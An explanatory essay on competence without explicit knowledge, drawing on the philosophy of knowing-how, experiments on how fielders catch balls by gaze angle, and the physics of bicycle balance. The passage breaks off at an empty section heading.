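# Skill without understanding: how people and machines can do what they cannot explain

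## Ability, knowledge and understanding: the terms

People can do many things that they cannot explain. They catch balls, ride bicycles and speak their first language grammatically, but few could state the mechanics or the grammar. Philosophers disagree about whether such skill is a form of knowledge. Psychologists try to measure how much of it a skilled person can report, and engineers face the same gap between skill and explanation when they build machines to do what people do easily. These fields use "know" and "understand" in slightly different senses, which accounts for some of their apparent disagreements.

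A woman stands 20 metres from a friend who throws her a ball. She takes two steps back without deliberating and catches it. If the friend asks how she knew to go back and not forward, she will probably have no good answer. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, put a similar question to eighteen young adults who all considered themselves better than average at ball games. As far as psychologists can tell, catchers make such decisions using the angle at which they look up at the ball and the way this angle changes during the flight. One of the eighteen mentioned the angle, a physics graduate student who was working out the answer from first principles and who got its use wrong. Some of the others credited "experience" but could not say what it had taught them. The rest said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight, which cannot be right, because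 a person in the ball's path cannot see when the ball gets there.

The catcher has competence, the reliable ability to do something well across varied conditions. An observer can test for it by throwing balls to her high and low, in wind and in poor light, and counting the catches. One lucky catch is not enough, and neither is catching balls only from a single spot at a single speed. Because competence is judged by behaviour alone, and not by what goes through her mind, a dog or a machine can have it too.

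Explicit knowledge is knowledge that its owner can state, or can recognise when somebody else states it. Implicit knowledge is information that guides behaviour although its owner cannot report it. If the changing angle guides the catcher and she cannot say so, her knowledge of it is implicit.

Some psychologists doubt that anyone has ever demonstrated skill without explicit knowledge. Shanks and St John reviewed the experiments in 1994 and found none that satisfied them. They required that the information people fail to report be the information that controls what they do, and that the experimenters have done all they reasonably could to draw it out. A person may say nothing because she is unsure of herself or lacks the words. The definition of explicit knowledge therefore includes recognition, so somebody who cannot describe a cue but can pick the right description from a list knows it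 explicitly.

The ability to report is only one way to distinguish explicit from implicit knowledge. The memory researcher Daniel Schacter used conscious recollection, and others look at whether a person can control the use of the information at will. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, tried to derive these criteria from a single analysis of what a mind represents. When a person knows that the animal in front of her is a cat, there is a content (this is a cat), an attitude towards it (knowing, as opposed to wishing or pretending), and somebody who has the attitude. A mind can represent only the content and leave the rest implicit in the way it uses that content. It can also represent the attitude, or all three, as in "I know that this is a cat". Implicitness therefore comes in degrees. A catcher's nervous system could register the movement of her gaze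 while nothing in her represents that she knows about it. The reporting test is cruder, but an experimenter can apply it just by asking.

### What it takes to know a fact

Whether the catcher knows the physics is a question about knowledge of facts. Philosophers usually approach it through justified true belief, the analysis on which a person knows that something is the case if it is true, she believes it, and her belief is justified. This is often called the traditional analysis, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) it was spelled out mainly by its twentieth-century critics.

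Truth is the least contested condition for knowledge. Nobody can know that eighty-four is prime, however sure they feel, because it is not. Sports fans may say they "knew" their team would lose a match that it went on to win, but most philosophers treat this as exaggeration.

The belief condition requires outright belief. Someone who thinks the home team will probably win, but accepts that it may not, has not settled the question in the way knowledge requires.

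The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. In the encyclopedia's example, William flips a coin and feels certain, for no reason, that it will land tails. It does, but he did not know that it would. A belief needs adequate support to meet the condition, but the believer need not have defended it. Most people know that five plus five is ten, even though they would struggle to justify that belief.

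In 1963 Edmund Gettier published cases in which a belief meets all three conditions but is true only by luck, so it is not knowledge. A person who reads the correct time off a stopped clock has a similar belief. Nearly all philosophers who study knowledge accept the objection, but no repair to the definition has won general agreement. With skilled people, though, the question is usually whether they meet the three conditions at all.

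People can be good at catching a ball without knowing that air resistance makes its path lopsided, so that the way down is not a mirror image of the way up. One good catcher has never thought about the shape of the path, so she fails the belief condition. Another is convinced that the path is symmetrical, perhaps on decent grounds, since school exercises tend to leave out the air. His belief is false, so he fails the truth condition. A third correctly guesses that the path is lopsided, but he fails the justification condition because he is only guessing.

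One could argue that the catcher who has no opinion still has tacit beliefs about the ball, by analogy with an example from the philosopher Colin Radford, but the analogy is weak. Radford imagined a man named Albert who takes a history quiz, thinks he is guessing, and correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603. He gets most of the other questions right too, so he must once have learned the facts. Radford held that Albert knows the date without believing it, while some of his critics reply that Albert believes it tacitly. But the catcher, unlike Albert, does not give the right answer when asked. Even if her nervous system does hold something like a belief, it is most plausibly about the movement of her own gaze, not about air resistance.

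### Three ways of describing the gap

Knowing how to do something seems different from knowing that something is the case. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) used this distinction to argue against a doctrine he tentatively traced to Plato, that an action is intelligent only if a private act of considering truths accompanies and guides it. He described a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but still plays stupidly. Ryle argued that the clever player's advantage therefore can't be that he knows more truths. He called his opponents intellectualists. Intellectualism, the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, has gained new defenders over the last twenty years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*.

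Ryle also rejected talk of "implicit" knowledge. He called it a "shuffle" to credit an untaught but skilful chess player with implicit knowledge of tactical maxims, because doing so kept the intellectualist's assumption after the evidence for it had gone. He thought know-how required more than competence. A circus seal performs its trick reliably because a trainer has drilled it, and Ryle counted that as habit. A person with a skill can judge her own performance, notice mistakes and correct them.

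Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wanted a theory of all knowledge, including scientific knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", such as how to cycle or swim, and adds that a skilled person may have an entirely wrong idea of how he does what he does. Polanyi explained this in terms of attention. A batsman attends to the ball while relying on his awareness of the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat. Polanyi found the same structure in diagnosing a disease, recognising a face and using words, and he concluded that all knowledge ultimately depends on it. His "tacit" is broader than "implicit", since a skier may be intensely aware of every part of his body and still be unable to name the principles that keep him upright.

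The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009), in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for cases in which an animal or machine does something well without understanding it. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its hosts' eggs out of the nest, but it does not need to understand this reason for doing so. Before Alan Turing, computers were people who did sums for a living and knew what arithmetic was. Turing showed that a machine could do the sums without that knowledge. Dennett argued that comprehension can build up by small steps from parts that have none, and that as competence grows, it becomes harder to believe that no comprehension is involved. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) restated his view that comprehension is almost always optional and that, where it does appear, in people as elsewhere, it is partial and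 variable.

### Conforming to a rule and being guided by one

A planet conforms to the law of gravitation, which means only that the law correctly describes how the planet moves around the sun. Nothing in the planet represents the law. A chess beginner who has learned to bring out her knights and bishops before her queen, and who mutters this rule to herself before moving a knight, is guided by the rule. The rule is part of the cause of her move, and being guided by it requires something in her to represent it.

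The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, showed that rules can describe how people speak without guiding them. Suppose two systems of English grammar have different rules but allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one system, and boys at another school learn it from the other. In the end they all sound alike. Both systems describe the speech of every boy, but each guides only the boys who studied it. Both also describe the speech of native English speakers without guiding any of them.

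For Quine, a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers thought that native speakers follow rules they cannot state. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what observation could show which of two sets of rules speakers follow if both fit everything they accept as a sentence. Most philosophers think Chomsky answered this question, though King argues in *Quine and Chomsky* that he did not.

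The same demand applies to the catcher. "Run to the place where the ball will land" and "run so that your gaze keeps rising, more and more slowly" both bring her to the ball, but a fielder who had worked out the landing place could run there and wait, while one who only controlled the angle of her gaze would arrive at the same moment as the ball. Film of fielders can therefore provide evidence for one rule over the other. It cannot so easily show whether the better-supported rule guides the fielder or merely describes her movements. Shanks and St John raised the possibility that such rules exist only as connection strengths in a neural network, which presumably nobody could report. It is debatable whether connection strengths represent a rule or just produce behaviour that conforms to one.

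Expertise makes it harder to tell whether someone is following a rule or only acting in a way that fits it. Ryle thought that maxims belong in "manuals for novices" and that the good chess player plays according to the principles without thinking of them. A beginner's rule is easy to detect because she can state it. A master may still be following the same rule without being able to state it, or may no longer be following it even though her play still fits it.

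### What a skilled agent may not know

A person can therefore perform well while lacking any of three kinds of knowledge. She may not know the science, meaning the laws that explain why her action succeeds. For the catcher these are gravity and air resistance, and an examiner can test her on them in a written exam. She may not know her method, meaning the cues and steps she actually uses. To test this, an experimenter has to find out what the cues are before asking her about them. She may not know her limits, meaning which tasks she can and cannot do. An experimenter can test this by asking her to predict, before each throw, whether she will catch the ball, and then comparing her predictions with the results.

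A person can have one of these kinds of ignorance without the others. The physics student in the catching study knew the science but could not work out his own method from it. Someone who has read Reed and colleagues knows the method but may have only a vague understanding of air resistance. Ryle remarked that a man might know the general truths about driving well enough to teach them and still drive badly. The cuckoo chick does not know why its behaviour benefits it, and this is the same kind of ignorance as the catcher's ignorance of mechanics. Polanyi's remark about things we know but cannot tell is about method.

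People commonly draw three claims from the gap between doing and explaining. The most modest is that a person can have a skill without knowing the science behind it. A few people who catch balls well but have no beliefs about air resistance, or false ones, are enough to establish this. Their example does not show whether learning the science would improve anyone's catching, and intellectualists can still argue that skill consists in knowing facts of some other kind.

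A bolder claim is that the gap between what people can do and what they can explain is why robots lag behind people in physical skill. Programmers can write down only what somebody can state, the argument goes, and people cannot state how they move. Economists call this idea Polanyi's paradox. Since roboticists know mechanics, the argument has to rest on people's ignorance of their own method rather than of the science. It also assumes that robots get their skill from written instructions, but some robots learn their policy, the function from sensor readings to motor commands, from examples or by practice.

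The remaining claim is that capable systems, both people and AI models, may not understand the limits of their own abilities. If they don't know the science behind a skill or the method they use, that is not evidence that they don't know those limits. A catcher who explains badly how she catches may still judge very well which balls she can reach, and let the others go.

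## How people catch a ball, and what they say they do

The best-supported account of how people catch a ball goes back to the physicist Seville Chapman, who in 1968 worked out how a flying ball looks to a person standing where it will land.

### The view from the landing point

Suppose a ball leaves the thrower's hand at the height of the catcher's eyes and meets no air resistance. Its horizontal speed is v, its initial upward speed is u, and gravity accelerates it downward at g = 9.81 m/s². After t seconds the ball has travelled a horizontal distance vt, and its height above eye level is ut − ½gt². The height returns to zero at time T = 2u/g, so u = gT/2, and the height at time t can also be written as ½gt(T − t).

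A catcher at the landing point stands vT from the thrower, so at time t the ball is still v(T − t) away from her. Her angle of gaze, α, is the angle between the horizontal and the line from her eye to the ball. Its tangent is the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from her:

tan α = ½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt/(2v)

The factor T − t cancels. Gravity and horizontal speed are constant, so the tangent rises at a constant rate from the throw to the catch.

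A ball launched with horizontal and upward speeds of 10 metres per second stays up for 20/9.81 = 2.04 seconds and comes down 20.4 metres away. For a catcher standing at that spot, the tangent of the gaze angle grows by 0.49 every second and reaches 1, or 45 degrees, as the ball arrives. The angle itself also rises throughout, but more and more slowly, by about 14 degrees in the first half second and about 8 degrees in the last. The ball is falling for half of this time, but its approach raises the catcher's line of sight faster than its fall lowers it.

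The table gives the tangent for this catcher and for two others who are standing in the wrong place.

| Seconds after the throw | At the landing point (20.4 m) | 4 m too far back (24.4 m) | 4 m too close (16.4 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 2.86 |
| 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.09 | ball already overhead |

For the catcher who is too far back, the tangent peaks at 0.42 after nearly a second and a half, then drops to zero as the ball falls in front of her. For the one who is too close, it grows faster and faster, without limit, until the ball passes 3.2 metres above her eyes, 1.64 seconds after the throw. Both can see their mistake well before the ball reaches them. The tangent for the catcher who is too far back grows by 0.19 in the first half second, 0.16 in the next and 0.07 in the one after, so its growth is already slowing while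 her gaze is still rising.

### Running by the angle of gaze

A catcher can use this pattern to decide how to move. If the tangent is rising at an increasing rate, the ball is going over her head, and she should back up, or slow down if she is running forward. If the rise is slowing, the ball will drop in front of her, and she should come forward, or slow down if she is running back. She keeps correcting until the ball arrives. Psychologists call this strategy optic acceleration cancellation. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* explains that the tangent corresponds to the height of the ball's image on an imaginary upright screen in front of the catcher. When the tangent rises at a constant rate, the image therefore does not accelerate.

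Chapman saw that the tangent also rises steadily when a catcher runs at the constant speed that brings her to the landing point together with the ball. Suppose she starts 4 metres behind that point and jogs forward at 1.96 metres per second. The horizontal gap between her and the ball closes at 11.96 metres per second instead of 10, so the tangent is gt/(2 × 11.96) and grows by 0.41 every second. He suggested that a fielder could find the right speed by looking for this steady rise.

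Real balls, however, do not fly in parabolas. By one estimate, air resistance can cut the distance of a well-hit baseball by up to 40 per cent. Fielders do not run at constant speed either. *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball* (McLeod and Dienes, 1996) explains why the strategy works anyway. When the ball comes back down to eye level, its height above the eye is zero, so the tangent of its angle of elevation must also be zero, unless the horizontal distance is zero. If the catcher has kept the tangent rising steadily, it is not zero, so the distance must be, and the ball is in front of her face. This argument holds whatever the shape of the ball's path or the rate of rise, provided she can run fast enough to keep the rate constant. Her running speed may vary.

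McLeod and Dienes filmed six skilled players, among them a professional footballer and a professional cricketer, as a bowling machine 45 metres away fired about fifty balls at each. The balls landed up to about 10 metres in front of or behind the player, in an unpredictable order. Players accelerated all the way on long runs and sped up and then slowed down on short ones, but the tangent of their angle of gaze rose at a nearly constant rate on both. In a sample of 42 successful catches, only three showed a statistically reliable departure from a steady rise. Because the test could have missed some departures, the researchers also calculated how the tangent would have changed if the player had been heading for a point 2 metres from the ball, just out of reach. In the runs they plotted, the tangent always stayed within those limits.

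They also filmed a catch that failed. The ball was going to land about 6 metres behind the player, who started late, and the tangent rose too fast throughout the flight. He kept accelerating until the ball passed just beyond his outstretched hand. A player who had reached a similar ball in time had stopped accelerating once the rise became steady.

A fielder can follow the rule towards a ball she has no hope of reaching, because the rule does not account for how fast she can run. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, tested whether people judge a ball's catchability by optical acceleration and concluded that they do not. Fielders must therefore judge which balls they can reach in some other way.

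### Dawkins and Gigerenzer

In *The Selfish Gene* the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote of a man catching a ball that "he behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations". Dawkins supposed that something equivalent to the mathematics goes on unconsciously. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made this passage his standard example of how not to explain a skill. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, object that there is no evidence that brains do such calculations. To compute the ball's path, the catcher would need its initial speed and angle, the air resistance, the wind and the spin. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, argues that estimating these numbers is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

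Gigerenzer's alternative is the gaze heuristic. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that ignores most of the available information. In the best-known form of this one, the player fixes their eyes on the ball, starts running, and adjusts their speed to keep their angle of gaze constant. But fielders' measured angle of gaze rises throughout the run, and McLeod and Dienes showed that holding it constant would be a bad idea while the ball is still climbing. If the catcher in the example who is 4 metres too far back fixed her angle half a second after the throw, she would have to retreat nearly 12 metres to keep it for another half second, when she should be going forward. Gigerenzer says that the simple form applies only when the ball is already high in the air. Otherwise the player should run so that the ball's image rises at a constant rate. The films support this second rule.

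Dawkins did write "as if". If he meant only that the man catches the ball, nobody would disagree, but the remark explains nothing. If he meant that the man moves like someone who has worked out the ball's path, researchers can test the claim with film, because such a person could go to the landing place early and wait. The players whom McLeod and Dienes filmed were still moving when they made the catch, unless they had only a metre or two to cover. McLeod and Dienes then gave one player more time by raising the angle of the machine from 45 to 64 degrees, so that the ball stayed up for about four seconds instead of three but landed at a similar distance from him. He ran more slowly and still arrived at the same moment as the ball.

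This evidence favors Gigerenzer's side of the argument. But steering by gaze also needs some computation, because the nervous system has to detect whether the rate of rise is changing. McLeod and Dienes did not claim to know how it does this. They also pointed out that a fielder might know where the ball will land but not use that knowledge.

Some people who use a rule of this kind can state it. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of a US Airways plane just after take-off from New York. Its co-pilot, Jeffrey Skiles, later explained how the crew judged whether they could glide to an airport. A point on the ground that the plane cannot reach moves up in the windshield, and a point that it will overfly moves down. The airport moved up, so they landed on the Hudson River. Gigerenzer considers this a version of the gaze heuristic that the crew used consciously.

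### Whether catchers also predict

Some catches seem to require predicting where the ball will land. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays caught a ball about 145 metres from home plate that had seemed uncatchable. According to *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* (Postma, den Otter and Zaal, 2014), Chodosh, Lifson and Tabin cited this catch in *Science* in 1995. They claimed that outfielders as good as Mays can tell where the ball will go from the first part of its flight and need not watch the rest. Spectators also report seeing fielders wait under a ball. McLeod, Reed and Dienes replied in 2006 that a fielder who steers by gaze can also end up waiting, because if he is already at the right depth but off to one side, he may run sideways to the right spot and then stand there. Their explanation does not apply to a fielder who turns his back on the ball, since he cannot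 steer by a gaze angle while looking elsewhere.

A computer model can produce both kinds of catch. Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, simulated a catcher with blurred vision away from the centre of gaze, a reaction delay and a limit on running speed based partly on Usain Bolt's sprint data. The simulated catcher continually estimates where the ball is and how uncertain that estimate is. At every step it plans the movements that should bring it to the ball with the least effort and uncertainty, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again. Although the model had no built-in rule about gaze angles, the tangent of the catcher's gaze angle rose steadily, about as precisely as in human catchers, when the ball flew 15 metres in 3 seconds and the catcher started about 6 metres from the landing point. Other rules psychologists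 had proposed, for balls that come down to one side, also held.

When Belousov and colleagues launched the ball too far for their simulated catcher to reach by running backwards, it turned away, ran forward at full speed relying on its estimate of the ball's path, and then turned round to find the ball. None of the gaze rules held during this run. Whether the catcher watched or predicted depended on how reliable its prediction was and how long its reaction delay was compared with the flight. An outfielder with three seconds to spare and a delay of a fifth of a second has time to watch, while a baseball catcher behind the plate has only a fraction of a second.

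The simulation cannot show what happens in a human brain, but it does show that a steadily rising tangent is weaker evidence for the gaze rule than it seems, because a catcher who plans and predicts will produce the same pattern in ordinary conditions. A person's movements can fit a rule that does not guide them, as with Quine's two grammars.

Telling the two accounts apart requires conditions in which they predict different movements. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) created such conditions by changing gravity in virtual reality. Their model calculates how long the ball has left in the air. Someone who knows how big the ball is can judge its distance from its apparent size. At the moment of the throw, distance multiplied by the speed at which the gaze is rising gives the ball's upward speed, and upward speed and gravity give the flight time. In the worked example,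 a distance of 20.4 metres times 0.49 per second gives an upward speed of 10 metres per second, and twice that divided by 9.81 gives a flight time of 2.04 seconds. If gravity is stronger than normal, a person who expects normal gravity will overestimate the flight time and run accordingly. The gaze rule doesn't use gravity, so a wrong expectation about gravity wouldn't affect a person who follows it.

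Eleven people each completed 900 trials in which they walked to intercept virtual footballs that landed 3 metres from where they started. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent stronger or 10 per cent weaker. The predictive model reproduced the way participants' paths changed with gravity, but a model based on gaze angles did not, even with extra adjustable parameters. The best fit came from assuming that people mostly used the gravity they saw in the simulation and gave Earth's gravity a weight of about a fifth. They tended to overestimate the remaining time when gravity was strong.

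That is the best evidence so far that people predict even while they are watching the ball. Under normal gravity, though, the two models are nearly indistinguishable. The task also differed from fielding in ways that gave participants good reason to predict. The ball met no air resistance and disappeared for the last tenth of its flight. Participants pressed a button when they thought it had come back to eye level, and they got no feedback on whether they were right.

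Research on batting suggests that people combine prediction and steering. Cricket batters move their eyes ahead to the point where they expect the ball to bounce, then use what they see after the bounce to adjust the stroke. *Predictive and prospective control strategies of elite batters during interception tasks* (2026) places prediction and continuous steering on a continuum. For a high ball coming straight at a fielder who has time to run, steering by gaze is still the simplest explanation that fits the films. It fails when the fielder has to look away, and it probably contributes little when the flight is very short.

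### What catchers report

Reed and colleagues wanted to know how much of this catchers are aware of. They chose catching partly because anybody can report whether their gaze is going up or down. If catchers misdescribe their gaze, it can't be because the signal is impossible to describe, as a sceptic could argue about the signals behind balance on a bicycle.

In their first experiment, described earlier, only one of eighteen people mentioned the angle of gaze. Those who said they used the highest point of the flight typically gave a rule: stay put if it is halfway between thrower and catcher, run forward if it is nearer the thrower, and run back if it is nearer the catcher. But catchers can't see the highest point, and it comes too late to be the cue, because fielders set off in the right direction before the ball gets there. The people who gave this answer seem to have pictured the flight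 from the side, as in a textbook diagram.

In the second experiment, the researchers explained the cue, the angle of gaze, to 24 university students, using the examples of a rocket going up and a parachutist coming down. They then asked the students to imagine a ball thrown gently from 8 metres away and to describe how their gaze would move if the ball landed short, if they caught it at knee height, in front of the eyes or high above the head, or if it flew over them. Three judges scored the descriptions. Their agreement was statistically significant but weak, 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so small differences between the scores mean little.

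Average accuracy ranged from 98 per cent for the easiest of the five flights to 28 per cent for the ball caught in front of the eyes, which is the catch people usually aim for. For that ball, most students wrongly thought that their gaze would go up and then down. They rated their confidence about the same for all five flights, on a scale from 0 (a pure guess) to 10 (certain), so they could not tell which answer was wrong. The seven students who played for the university or their region did no better than the others. The pattern was the same when the researchers asked a new group to imagine running to the ball instead of standing still.

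Reed and colleagues suspect that even the correct answers came from a wrong theory. If people assume that their gaze does whatever the ball does, they will be right about a ball that drops in front of them, since both go up and come down. They will also be right about a ball that flies overhead, since it finishes above them. The theory gives the wrong answer only for a ball that arrives at eye level. This would explain why people were equally confident in their right and wrong answers, since all of them would come from the same theory. A catcher who followed the theory, running so that her gaze went up and then down, would always let the ball drop in front of her.

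In the third experiment, nine students chose from seven descriptions, including the correct one, "up at a decreasing rate". They chose once after imagining the five flights. Then the researchers told them to concentrate on how their gaze moved, threw each of them 20 balls, and asked them to choose again immediately after each one. A video camera recorded where the ball and their eyes were.

For the catch that each student made closest to eye level, the film showed that their gaze rose throughout, at a decreasing rate. One of the nine students picked the correct description. Six said that their gaze had gone up and then stayed constant, and two that it had gone up and then dropped sharply at the last moment. Although "up and then constant" is an understandable description of a slowing rise, the gaze in the worked example still climbs 8 degrees in the last half second, and Dienes and McLeod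 had found in an earlier experiment that catchers respond to changes at steeper angles than these, where the rise is harder to see.

Among these nine, the two skilled players were more confident than the non-players but no more accurate. Their confidence averaged 7.70 out of 10, compared with 5.35 for the non-players, while accuracy was around three quarters in both groups.

### Is the catcher's knowledge implicit?

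A wrong answer does not by itself show that a person is guided by something she cannot report. In some experiments, people study strings of letters that follow a made-up grammar and can then tell new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, though they cannot state the grammar. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argued that these people often cannot state the rules because they are not using them, and have instead memorised fragments of the strings.

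Their information criterion rules out cases like this, because it requires that the information people fail to report be the information that controls their behaviour. Their sensitivity criterion concerns how hard the experimenters have tried to draw the information out. Someone may know something while acting and forget it before answering a questionnaire.

Reed and colleagues come close to meeting the sensitivity criterion, because they let people choose from a list and asked them within moments of the catch. The score for a ball caught in front of the face rose from 0.28 when students described an imagined ball in their own words to 0.44 when they chose from a list, and to 0.53 when they chose straight after a catch. Neither increase was statistically reliable on its own, and the total increase was borderline (p = 0.051), but with only nine people in the last experiment, a real effect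 could easily have gone undetected. A better test might draw out a little more knowledge. The usual explanation, that people know the answer but are too unsure to give it, does not fit students who gave the wrong answer as confidently as the right ones.

The information criterion is harder to meet. Nobody caught a ball in the first two experiments, so Reed and colleagues had to assume that their participants steer by gaze, as the fielders in earlier studies appear to. Filming the third group could not confirm this, because anyone who stands in the right place sees a gaze angle that rises at a decreasing rate, however she got there. Reed and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that, for a ball coming straight at the fielder, theirs was the only theory in the literature, and that it accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the data. They add that any other cue people were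 consciously using would have to be so closely tied to the gaze angle that they could work out the answer when asked about the angle.

That last argument assumes a lot about what people can work out. Someone who consciously expects the ball to land on a particular spot may have no idea what this implies about her gaze, just as people get many paper problems about moving objects wrong. Since 2009 the claim that the gaze rule is the only theory has also become outdated, because the predictive model of Aguado and López-Moliner covers the same catches. But that model also starts from the speed at which the gaze rises, so if it is right, catchers still depend on a movement of their gaze that they describe wrongly. Reed and colleagues have therefore made a good case that catchers use information they cannot report, and a weaker one that they use it in the way the gaze rule describes.

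Reed and colleagues agree with Shanks and St. John that a rule like this may exist only as connection strengths in a neural network, which would explain why nobody can state it. They do not think the brain contains a sentence about gaze angles. In 2003 McLeod and Maass built a network that received the changing gaze angle and produced a forward or backward acceleration. They started with random variants, kept those that got closest to the ball and recombined them, and after about fifty generations the network ran just as human catchers do. But the students in the second and third experiments only had to say whether their eyes had been going up or down, not state a rule. Reed and colleagues are willing to call what the connections hold knowledge, though whether it is also an unconscious belief is a separate question.

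## How riders keep a bicycle upright

A bicycle with its steering locked falls over in the same way whether it is moving or standing still, so forward speed alone does not hold it up. Speed lets the rider steer the wheels sideways to keep them underneath her.

### Steering into the fall

A bicycle balances when the combined centre of mass of bicycle and rider is directly above the line between the points where the tyres touch the road. If the centre of mass drifts to one side of this line, gravity pulls it further to that side, and the pull grows with the lean. In a simple model with the centre of mass a metre above the road, an uncorrected lean soon starts doubling about every fifth of a second.

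When a bicycle starts to fall to the left, the rider steers left. The wheels curve left and come back underneath her, just as someone balancing a broomstick on her palm moves her hand in the direction the stick is falling. The engineer W. J. M. Rankine described this in 1869, according to *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects* (Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues, 2011). Leaning the body helps much less, although circus performers can balance a stationary bicycle that way.

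On a curve, the road pushes the tyres sideways, towards the inside of the curve. This push acts at ground level, well below the centre of mass, so it tends to roll the bicycle upright. Let θ be the angle of lean from the vertical, m the mass of rider and bicycle, and h the distance from the road to the centre of mass, measured along the leaning bicycle. The road's upward push equals the weight, mg, and acts at a horizontal distance h sin θ from the centre of mass, so it tips the bicycle further over with a torque of mgh sin θ. Going round a circle of radius r at speed v takes a sideways push of mv²/r. It acts at a vertical distance h cos θ below the centre of mass, so its righting torque is (mv²/r)h cos θ. The lean stays constant when the two torques are equal:

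mgh sin θ = (mv²/r)h cos θ

r = v²/(g tan θ)

Mass and height cancel, so a child and a heavy adult need the same radius at the same lean and speed. For a lean of 5 degrees at 5 metres per second, an easy cycling speed, the radius is 25/(9.81 × 0.0875), or about 29 metres. At 2.5 metres per second it is about 7 metres, because halving the speed divides the radius by four. If the wheels are a metre apart, the front wheel has to turn about 2 degrees at the higher speed and about 8 degrees at the lower one. This is one reason slow riders swing their handlebars so much.

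### Knowing the formula and being able to ride

Michael Polanyi, who used the cyclist as an example of someone who knows more than he can tell, stated nearly the same rule. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966), he wrote that a rider who is off balance by an angle a must curve towards that side, with a radius proportional to v²/a. He used the angle itself instead of its tangent. The two differ by less than 0.3 per cent at 5 degrees and by about 4 per cent at 20 degrees, so his rule is accurate enough for ordinary riding.

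He added that nobody can learn to balance by keeping this rule in mind. He compared the learner to a person wearing spectacles that swap left and right, who knows that he only has to swap them back but still blunders about for days.

The formula also leaves out much of what a learner needs. It describes a bicycle in a steady turn. A rider who leans 5 degrees at 5 metres per second and follows a 29-metre curve will go round in a circle, still leaning 5 degrees. To come upright, she has to turn more tightly than the formula specifies, then straighten the handlebars before she reaches the vertical, or she will topple to the other side. The formula doesn't cover how to move her arms, and she can't measure her lean or the radius of her path while she rides.

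The formula is least useful at low speed, where many people learn. The sideways push it describes depends on the square of the speed and becomes too weak to hold up a bicycle that is barely moving. The Swiss Physical Society's *Physics of bicycle riding* explains that a related force then takes over. When the rider turns the handlebars quickly, the path of the front wheel kinks and the wheel moves sideways under her. At low speed, the rate at which she turns the bars therefore matters as well as the angle, but the formula does not include the rate.

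Conversely, being able to ride is no evidence that a person has the formula in any form, because every bicycle in a steady turn conforms to it at least approximately, even one without a rider.

### Bicycles without riders

A riderless bicycle, given a good push, can roll a long way without falling, and if something knocks it sideways, it may steer itself upright again. Physicists call this self-stability, and they took more than a century to find even a partly correct explanation of it.

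The French mathematician Emmanuel Carvallo in 1897, and Francis Whipple, a Cambridge undergraduate, in 1899, independently showed that the laws of motion allow a moving bicycle to balance itself. Their model bicycle consists of a rear frame, a handlebar assembly and two wheels. In Whipple's version, 25 numbers describe the shapes and masses of these parts. A typical modern bicycle becomes self-stable at around 3 metres per second.

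It was hard to explain why a leaning bicycle turns its own front wheel toward the lean. One explanation was that the spinning wheel acts as a gyroscope. When the bicycle leans to the right, the wheel produces a torque that turns the handlebars to the right. In 1910 the mathematician Felix Klein and the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld concluded that a bicycle could not balance itself without this effect.

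David Jones tested the idea in 1970 by trying to build a bicycle that nobody could ride. He mounted an extra disc that spun backwards and cancelled the gyroscopic effect, but he could still ride the bicycle without hands, though only barely. Jones thought trail mattered more. Trail is how far the front tyre touches the ground behind the line of the steering axis, as on a castor. It lets the road's upward push on a leaning bicycle turn the wheel towards the lean. When he altered the bicycle so that the tyre touched the ground in front of that line, he could not ride it without hands. Most later writers on bicycles assumed that the gyroscopic effect, trail, or both must be necessary.

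Kooijman and colleagues showed that a bicycle can balance itself without gyroscopic or caster effects. They found sign errors in Klein and Sommerfeld's calculation, then used Whipple's equations to design a bicycle that should balance without either effect. The one they built looks like a folding scooter, with small wheels, discs that spin the other way to cancel the wheels' gyroscopic effect, and a front tyre that touches the ground 4 millimetres ahead of the steering axis. When they pushed it off at more than 2.3 metres per second and struck it from the side, it wobbled and straightened up, and the measured motion matched the calculation reasonably well.

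This bicycle steers into a fall because its front assembly has a lower center of mass than its rear frame. A short object topples faster than a tall one, as a pencil standing on end falls faster than a broomstick, so the front would fall faster than the rear if the two were separate. Because a hinge joins them, this difference turns the wheel towards the fall.

Kooijman and colleagues could not find a simple explanation of why the front wheel turns by the right amount at the right time. Steering towards the fall is not enough to keep a bicycle upright. They also found designs with both gyroscopic wheels and positive trail that are unstable at every speed. Both features often help on ordinary bicycles, but they interact with the distribution of mass in ways that only the full equations describe.

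People rode well for generations before anyone knew this, and most good riders still don't know it. Ruina's scooter also obeys its equations without any knowledge of them.

### What riders do with the handlebars

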